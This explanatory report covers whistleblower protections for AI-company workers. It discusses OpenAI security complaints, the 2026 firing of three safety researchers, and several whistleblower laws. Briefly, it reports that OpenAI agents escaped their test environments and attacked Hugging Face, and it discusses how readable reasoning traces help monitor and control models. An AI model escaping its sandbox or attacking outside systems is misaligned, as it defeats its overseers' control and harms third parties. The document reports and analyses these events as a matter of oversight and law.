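Five senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's employment practices and how it identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, wrote separately on 1 August 2024 to ask for copies of the agreements. His spokesperson said his staff had already asked for documents and OpenAI had not provided them.

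Grassley also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to make disclosures to the federal government, and whether the company had agreed, according to *Sam Altman est accusé d'avoir manqué de transparence*, a French account of his letter. Employees who need such permission have little right to report the company. The answers to his questions would have been more useful than the text of the contracts.

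Bourgeois replied that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency, and that the company had updated its documents. If the updated documents match her description, they resolve the complaint for the future, but it remains unclear what the earlier contracts required. The whistleblowers' allegation is not a finding by the SEC. A right to go to government agencies also would not cover an engineer who wanted to ask an outside expert whether a breach was serious.

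### Years of complaints about access

OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said staff had told senior leaders and the board that the controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to get sensitive information fairly easily.

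One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Another was that the company kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-sharing service GitHub. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, which are closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check whether the changes had created vulnerabilities.

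Some of the staff who complained came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made the same point publicly when he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in its defences. OpenAI added that much of its most sensitive work was kept in separate, strictly controlled stores, that the monorepo did not contain the model weights, and that it now reviewed its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources confirmed that the company had also restricted access to sensitive work.

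Later events support the employees on at least one point. The Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI in July 2026 reached the monorepo. An intruder might once have found such a large store of code too tangled to be useful, but an AI agent can now search it. In August 2026, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. This was years after the first complaints but within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's break-in. The incidents seem to have persuaded the company where its employees had not, although it might have been preparing such a large reorganisation for longer.

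According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weaknesses in the company's security and in its monitoring of models under test. The warnings came before some of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments. Mint also reports that OpenAI has internal channels for such concerns.

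The employees raised their concerns before the incident, which counts in their favour. How much blame the executives deserve depends on exactly what the employees said. A warning that a particular sandbox could reach the internet would be damning, but a general complaint about insufficient monitoring would seem prophetic after almost any accident.

Neither report describes OpenAI punishing anyone for these complaints. The employees describe indifference, which protection from retaliation does not address. Even workers who can complain safely need someone else to report to if their managers won't act.

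Limiting access to sensitive research, as these employees wanted, gives spies fewer accounts to attack, but it also leaves fewer employees in a position to notice a theft or to know that the company has hidden one. OpenAI told everyone about the 2023 breach at a staff meeting. A more secretive company might have told only ten people, which would have made it much easier to identify anyone who leaked the news.

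### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings and later published the fullest account, which Mint republished.

Their main concern was the possible loss of readable reasoning traces, rather than a cyberattack. OpenAI's researchers had used such traces to work out how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face. All three had worked on a 2025 paper about the value of readable traces. By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. The three thought these designs would make models harder to control.

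They told many people inside the company. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

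Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt because he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. They wrote to each other on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had pressed for slower development of the most advanced models and had signed an open letter on the subject in the summer, along with more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies.

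On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

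Two of them say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside organisations, and the third names a different reason:

- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes.
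- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work, she says, and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

Balesni and Korbak add that OpenAI's leaders also cited their use of disappearing messages. They say none of the three received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

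OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, and said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The statement, as quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, does not say what the breach was.

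OpenAI's few specific remarks do little to explain the dismissals. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself, but she did not explain what it did object to.

### Whether this was whistleblowing

When the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. The case is less clear than that, although parts of it fit his description.

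When Balesni took his proposal to a board member, he was reporting a danger to someone able to act on it. But OpenAI says it punished the handling of information, not such reporting, and the researchers' own accounts of their dismissals centre on contact with outsiders. Greenblatt was working for an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, so he was not simply an outsider, but he was not a regulator or a police officer and had no power to make OpenAI do anything.

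The three researchers' defence is also unusual for whistleblowers, who typically admit disclosing something and argue that the disclosure was justified. These researchers say they disclosed no secrets. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also say they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. If that is right, they were doing their jobs, and a rule that protects people who reveal wrongdoing is an odd fit for people who say they revealed nothing. It is a separate question whether any law in force covered them, or Aschenbrenner before them.

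The line is harder to draw because they were worried about the design of new models, which is also among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. An employee can describe the danger to an outside expert in general terms, as Balesni says he did. But the expert will want to know how the design works, and the more fully the employee answers, the stronger the company's case for dismissal. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in October, when it agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's. It told its employees to share information with METR staff but excluded model architectures, which it said carried a high risk of leaking.

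In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In 2024, the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted employees to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation as long as they protected trade secrets. The 2026 dispute is about that condition, which OpenAI says the researchers broke and they say they kept.

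### Why the motive stays out of reach

OpenAI cited contact with outsiders, or leaks it suspected had resulted from that contact, as grounds for firing Aschenbrenner in 2024 and at least two of the three researchers in 2026. This pattern doesn't show whether the grounds were genuine or a pretext. People who worry about a danger tend to discuss it with experts elsewhere, so they are more likely than their colleagues to break a confidentiality rule, and a company that enforced the rule fairly would still fire many of them. The same pattern would appear if a company disliked its critics and searched their messages until it found a reason to fire them.

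Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. All three researchers had been criticising the industry in public for weeks before they were called in. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that on 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. More than a thousand people at the leading companies had signed the same letter as Wang, so OpenAI could have picked many other people if it had wanted to punish opinions. The investigation also began with a news story about a closely guarded design, and any company would have wanted to find the source of that story.

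Other facts favour the researchers. They say OpenAI gave none of them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. It fired all three in the same hour, although Wang says the reason was an executive's email, which has little to do with the outside contacts that Balesni and Korbak say the company held against them. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, whose published findings embarrassed the company. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, a normal policy that can protect employees, but these three had already made their case public and invited the company to send them its specific concerns in writing.

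The dismissals may also have been an honest mistake. Balesni later wrote that part of him would rather attribute his firing to a botched inquiry by tired, paranoid people at the end of a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Security staff looking for a leaker will find disappearing messages suspicious, though Korbak says such messages are a basic precaution in Silicon Valley.

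The best test would be to compare the three with colleagues who did the same things. OpenAI questioned other employees in the same investigation. If some of them had also used Signal with disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the company would have to explain why it treated them differently. Its account would be much more believable if it had previously fired people for similar conduct who had no record of criticizing the company. OpenAI has not made public any of the records that would settle this.

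In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection for AI workers, treat the firing as part of a pattern but concede that almost no one could prove it was retaliation. The timing suggests retaliation, but only weakly, because a safety executive at a company that constantly launches products will nearly always have objected to something recently.

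All these dismissals happened at OpenAI. OpenAI may dismiss such employees more often than other companies do, or its dismissals may be better known because the press watches it closely and its staff talk readily. Google DeepMind employees also signed the 2024 letter. Jacob Coxon, who warned in September 2026 that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives, had resigned from Anthropic, so his case is not evidence of how Anthropic treats critics who stay. Employees who raised a concern and got it fixed would have had little reason to contact a reporter. The known cases therefore can't show how often AI companies retaliate, or whether OpenAI does so more than others.

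The effect on other employees depends much less on the motive. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had acted fairly, because its staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs but not what they did. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is going on. An auditor investigating a theft of model weights would depend on these conversations, since the logs may show that someone copied a file but not what management said when it found out.

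## Whistleblower laws in force, applied to an undisclosed breach

An employee who is afraid to talk may have more legal protection than she thinks, or much less. In the United States, her protection depends mainly on whether someone has broken a law and on whom she tells, and often less on how serious the danger is.

### The parts of a whistleblower statute

A whistleblower statute usually settles six matters:

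1. Who has protection: every employee, for example, or only those at companies with publicly traded shares.
2. Which subjects they may report, such as fraud, any violation of law or a danger to the public.
3. What they must believe. Most statutes require reasonable grounds for the report but still protect an employee who turns out to be wrong.
4. Which recipients count. Regulators, the police and the employee's own managers usually do.
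5. Who has to prove what if the employee sues.
6. What a successful employee gets, such as the job back, lost pay or legal costs.

The conditions on who is covered, what they report, what they believe and whom they tell must all be met, so an engineer with excellent evidence has no claim if she gives it to a recipient the law does not cover.

The burden of proof matters most when outsiders cannot establish the company's motive for a dismissal, as with the dismissals at OpenAI. In an ordinary lawsuit, the employee must prove that she was dismissed because of her report, using evidence that is mostly in the company's files. Many whistleblower statutes require her to prove only that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

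Her rights also depend on where she works. For the American laws, suppose that the engineer in the test case works in California.

### Federal law and fraud against investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, reproduces the law's whistleblower section on its page *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The section bars publicly traded companies and their contractors from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of misconduct. The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or another federal offence involving fraud against shareholders. She may tell a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power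 to investigate.

The employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't decided within 180 days, she can go to federal court. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. The employer can't use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The engineer's protection under this section depends first on whether the provider or its parent company has listed shares. Google's parent does. Anthropic is still preparing to offer shares to the public, so its staff could not yet rely on this section unless a court treated the company as a contractor of a listed one. Even at Google, the engineer would need grounds to think that management had misled shareholders or broken an SEC rule by hiding the theft. The loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars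 to train might well matter to investors, but an engineer seldom knows what the company has told them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money but covers fewer people. Its text on GovInfo defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that an employee who has told only her employer does not meet this definition. The Act now protects an employee who reports internally only if she also reported to the SEC before her employer retaliated, according to Zuckerman Law's *Dodd Frank Whistleblower Protection Post Digital Realty*. The report to the SEC must be in writing, according to National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post Digital Realty*.

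An employee who wins under Dodd-Frank gets twice her lost pay. She usually has three years from when she learns of the retaliation to sue, instead of 180 days. If her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays her between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. She can report anonymously through a lawyer, but must identify herself before the SEC pays an award. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people since the programme began in 2012.

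Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to any employer, and US securities law forbids fraud in private share sales too. An engineer at an unlisted provider would therefore have plausible grounds to report the company to the SEC if it had raised money from investors while hiding the theft. To be sure of protection from retaliation, she would have to write to the SEC before complaining to her manager, although most companies ask staff to raise concerns internally first.

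These two laws do not protect someone who tells an outside safety researcher or a journalist about a breach. Two Boeing auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls argued that they were protected because information given to the press may reach the authorities. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media.

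### California's general statute and the intruder's crime

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Her employer may not punish her for reporting, even if reporting is part of her job, or for a report it merely suspects she has made or is about to make. The latest amendment took effect in January 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*.

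The burden of proof favours the employee. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) reports that in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that the framework in section 1102.6 governs these claims. The employee must show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent reasons. An employee who wins can recover damages and attorney's fees, plus a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The penalty alone would do little to deter a company that can threaten an employee's equity. Kokotajlo, for example, stood to lose nearly $2 million.

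This statute can protect the engineer even if management had no legal duty to disclose the theft. The intruders committed a crime by breaking into the provider's computers and copying its secrets, and section 1102.5 does not require the violation to be the employer's. A California appeals court accepted this reading in 2015 in *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian*, in which a dental practice had dismissed a worker who told the police that someone had stolen her ring at work. An engineer who tells the FBI that someone has stolen the company's model is reporting a crime in much the same way.

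The provider would probably reply that she had revealed a trade secret. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". The weights are surely a trade secret, but the fact that someone copied them is less obviously one. The engineer would be safest if she gave the FBI the date and the evidence of the transfer and left out how the model works.

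The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives the engineer some protection. It grants immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects people who include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law, so the provider could not successfully sue the engineer under those laws for such a disclosure to the FBI.

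Her employer could still try to dismiss her. The Act gives her immunity from liability, but to get her job back she would need another statute, such as section 1102.5. The immunity also ends if she gives the same secret to a researcher or a journalist. The Act's most useful feature may be that it covers disclosures to a lawyer, so the engineer can show one her evidence and get advice before she decides whom else to tell.

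### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 protects the engineer only because the intruders have already committed a crime. If she had warned the authorities a month earlier that too many people could download the weights, she would have been describing bad security, which is often legal. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo to OpenAI's board was probably a warning of this kind. The law therefore gives employees more protection for reporting a theft than for warning about weak security that could lead to one.

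Bullock and Arnold describe the same gap with a different example. A company's own tests show that users could get round its new model's safeguards and have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. In a hurry to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. A determined prosecutor might find a criminal law that fits after a disaster, but until then an employee can't be confident that the company has broken any law. If she reported the results in confidence to a government agency and lost her job, it is doubtful that she could do anything about it.

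Fast-moving technology makes this worse, because courts take years to decide how old laws apply to it. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether its practices were legal, new sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those sites until 2005.

A law can avoid the problem by protecting people who report a danger, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Federal employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers already have such protection, as do railway workers who report hazardous conditions. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give similar protection to workers at AI companies.

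The main difficulty is that danger is harder to judge than illegality. A court can look up whether a company broke a regulation, but it would have to decide for itself whether an employee reasonably feared something that no AI model had yet done. The danger from a worn railway track is much easier to judge. Words like "specific" and "substantial" exclude the vaguest fears, but Bullock and Arnold accept that they would probably also exclude reports about highly speculative future harms.

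### California's SB 53

California tried to fill this gap with SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

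The law protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It has two definitions of these incidents. For the incident reports that companies must file, a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while in the whistleblower chapter, property damage or loss is enough. But that chapter uses the term only to define covered employees, so the broader definition protects more people without expanding what they may report.

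The engineer is probably a covered employee if her job is to guard the weights, but she may not be if she runs the data centre and happened to notice a large transfer. If she isn't covered, she can still rely on section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves in place and which protects reports that the company has violated SB 53.

A covered employee can report either of two things. One is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

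- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer can cite the word "storage" to argue that the danger comes from how the company kept the weights, but she would still have to connect the theft to one of these outcomes. If the thieves direct the stolen model's hacking, the attack may fall outside the definition because humans would be overseeing it. She would have a much stronger case if the company's tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a security engineer may never see those tests.

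She can also report that the developer has violated SB 53, which is probably the easier route. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, and it risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't comply with that framework. Suppose the provider's framework promised that two people would approve every transfer of weights, and the engineer found a transfer in the logs that nobody had approved. She could report this without having to predict a catastrophe. If the framework contained only general assurances, she would have much less to report, so her protection depends partly on how specific her employer made the framework.

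SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If the provider claimed its weights were secure after losing them, she would have something else to report. If it said nothing, she probably would not, because nobody has been harmed and the provider therefore has no incident to report under the law.

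Under SB 53, a covered employee may take her report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports and also accepts reports from the public. If she went there, she would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection. The list also omits outside researchers and journalists. A safety researcher at OpenAI could therefore have a claim under SB 53 if she warned a board member about a dangerous design, but not if she told only METR.

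A protected report might not lead to public disclosure. California's Attorney General can pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the state's public records law does not apply to it. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymized and aggregated annual summary of such reports, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. A reader of the summary might learn that an employee had reported a danger, but probably not that a particular company's model weights had been stolen.

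### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees need only good faith to use it, a lower standard than the "reasonable cause" that the ban on retaliation requires. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report concerned.

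In the test case, this could bypass the executives who chose silence and inform board members they had not told about the theft. Anonymity would give the engineer little protection, however, if the executives knew she was the only engineer aware of it. The updates also don't oblige the company to act. It could truthfully tell her every month that it had decided to take no action.

If the company retaliates, the employee has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. If she wins, a court may order the company to pay her attorney's fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer who will take the case. She can also ask for an order to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The court must consider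 whether the company's action would discourage other covered employees from speaking up when it decides whether to grant the order, and an appeal does not suspend it.

SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports or disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. The company must tell these employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them every year. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers would conflict with this ban if a company used them today to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but the ban would not help an employee who wanted to criticise the company publicly.

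### The argument over the late amendments

The California Legislature changed SB 53 substantially in the last days before passing it on 13 September. The 11 September hearing analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), covers the text as amended on 5 September. The Legislature's list of late changes includes removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

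Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that the amendments restricted eligibility and weakened safeguards. Luskin (2025) is critical overall, as the title *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* indicates, but credits the law with protecting internal reports, requiring a secure channel and making companies post employees' rights.

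SB 53's exclusion of contractors looks like a weakness, since a contractor can have access that many employees lack. A contractor's employee reportedly let others use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. A contractor who discovered a theft of model weights would have no protection under SB 53, even if she did the same work as a covered employee.

The main argument for narrower laws is that they protect trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad statute could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors and claim to be whistleblowers. This is a good reason to limit who may receive reports and what the reports may cover. It is a weak reason to limit which workers may report, because a contractor who tells the Attorney General about a theft reveals no more to competitors than an employee who does the same.

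A better argument is that people who assess catastrophic risk for a living can recognise it more reliably, so the authorities get fewer false alarms. That makes sense for a subtle danger, such as a change in how a model reasons, but much less sense for a theft of weights, because noticing that someone has copied a file takes no expertise in catastrophic risk.

Bullock and Arnold, writing in June 2025, also mention that some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, including the investor Martin Casado, had reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. This was before the late amendments, so the broader earlier text evidently won some support from sceptics, though it may still have needed the amendments to pass.

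### The European Union

EU law would give little protection to an engineer in California because it works through the national laws of the member states. Suppose instead she works for the provider in Paris.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more kinds of people than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, according to the German trade article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. If an employer dismisses or demotes one of them after a report, it must prove that the report was not the reason. Companies with at least 50 employees must set up an internal reporting channel, but a worker may go straight to an authority. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach in an area of EU law that the Directive covers. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of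 the rules without literally violating them.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, became one of those areas on 2 August 2026 under Article 87, which applies the Directive to reports of infringements. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that until then, someone reporting an infringement had to rely mainly on confidentiality, although reports involving privacy, product safety or information security could already qualify for protection. In July 2026 the EU postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Enforcement of the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, still began in August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*.

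The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties and launched a reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can use it, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their name. Pingen reports that the AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether it is the right authority. The office then has three months to describe what it has done, or six in exceptional cases.

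An outside safety researcher would find it harder to report on her behalf. The AI Office's separate complaints tool is open to the public, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that complainants must identify themselves and can't use it to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. A third channel accepts complaints about those duties, but only from companies that build products on someone else's model.

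The engineer's main problem in reporting to the AI Office is identifying a breach of the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against attack. A successful theft suggests that the protection may have been inadequate but doesn't prove it, since a well-funded state might get through good defences. The provider could also argue that the security duty did not yet apply, because the stolen model is unreleased and the Act exempts development work on a model before it goes on the market. The engineer could reply that one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, extends the duty over the model's whole lifecycle where appropriate. She doesn't have to win that argument to be protected, because reasonable grounds are enough.

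The Directive also protects public disclosure under certain conditions, which none of the American laws here does. Its recitals include giving information to the media or to civil society organisations, so much the same conditions would probably apply whether she went to a newspaper or to an outside safety group. She may do so in any of these situations:

- She reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed.
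- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

If she waits for the AI Office, the thieves could have the model for three to six months before she may tell the press. She would have a fair argument for going sooner, since nobody can recall a copied file. But the Directive refers to danger to the public, and a court could decide that the theft, though irreversible, is not an imminent danger. The decision would again depend on what the model can do.

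If she meets the conditions, the provider can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, as long as she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. That belief would be hard to justify if she published the model's design as well as the fact of the theft. The Directive doesn't protect her from liability for a crime she committed to get the evidence, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

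### The United Kingdom

British law may fit the test case best. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added its rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These failures include a criminal offence, a danger to someone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of either. The offence need not be the employer's, so the engineer could report both the theft and management's decision to hide it.

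A report to a regulator qualifies if the government lists that regulator for the subject and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. The UK has no general AI regulator, so the engineer might struggle to find the right one.

She could tell an outside researcher or a journalist if she believed the information to be substantially true, was not acting for personal gain, and behaved reasonably. She would also need to have already raised the matter with her employer or a listed regulator, or have reason to fear that doing so would lead to punishment or the destruction of evidence. An employment tribunal would consider whom she told, so a private conversation with a security expert would be easier to defend than a newspaper interview. If the failure were exceptionally serious, she could disclose it without first going to her employer or a regulator. A worker who loses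 her job for a protected disclosure can claim uncapped compensation.

### What courts have yet to decide

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has been in force for less than a year, and the Directive has covered the AI Act only since August 2026, so courts have had little time to interpret either. A judge might read "responsible for" managing risk to cover every security engineer, or only the senior staff who sign off on risk assessments. A judge might also find that a developer's "activities" still pose a danger after thieves have taken the weights, or that the danger then comes only from the thieves.

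Courts took years to settle similar questions under older laws. In May 2011 the SEC adopted rules that treated employees who had complained only to their managers as protected under Dodd-Frank, and some appeals courts agreed. Almost seven years later, in *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these employees were not protected. Those who had relied on the SEC's rules and reported only internally had less protection than they thought. California enacted section 1102.6 in 2003, but courts disagreed about how it applied until *Lawson* in 2022.

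The table gives the most likely reading of each law, assuming that the engineer works where that law applies and that nobody has used the stolen model yet.

| Law | Telling a regulator or the police | Telling an outside safety researcher | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Protection at a listed company, if she reasonably suspects shareholder fraud or a violation of SEC rules | None | None |
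| Dodd-Frank Act | Protection if she writes to the SEC about a securities violation before the retaliation | None | None |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probable protection, because the theft is a crime; the trade secret exception is the main risk | None | None |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Immunity from trade secret claims if she reports in confidence, but no protection from dismissal | None | None |
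| California SB 53 | Protection for a covered employee who tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | None | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protection if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the provider breached the AI Act or another covered law | Probably only under the conditions for public disclosure | Only under the conditions for public disclosure |
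| UK Employment Rights Act | Protection if the regulator is on the government's list for that subject | Possible, if reasonable and usually after an internal or official report | Possible on the same conditions, but harder to justify |

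## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let the engineer in the test case report the theft of model weights as a security failure. Congress did not write its existing whistleblower laws for such thefts, so under federal law she now has to present the theft as something else, such as a fraud on investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 1792 in May 2025, and the House has its own version, H.R. 3460. Neither chamber has passed it.

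### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect workers who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", or something they reasonably believe to be one.

The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" a person, including a foreign entity, to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. Technology is emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy at least matches what people generally consider state of the art at the time. This excludes outdated models but almost certainly covers a leading provider's newest one.

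Because the definition includes the words "could potentially allow", it would protect a worker who reported weak security before anyone had exploited it, even if the weakness broke no rule. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about Chinese spying would probably qualify. Existing law protects an engineer who reports weak security much better after a theft than before one, and this definition would remove most of that difference.

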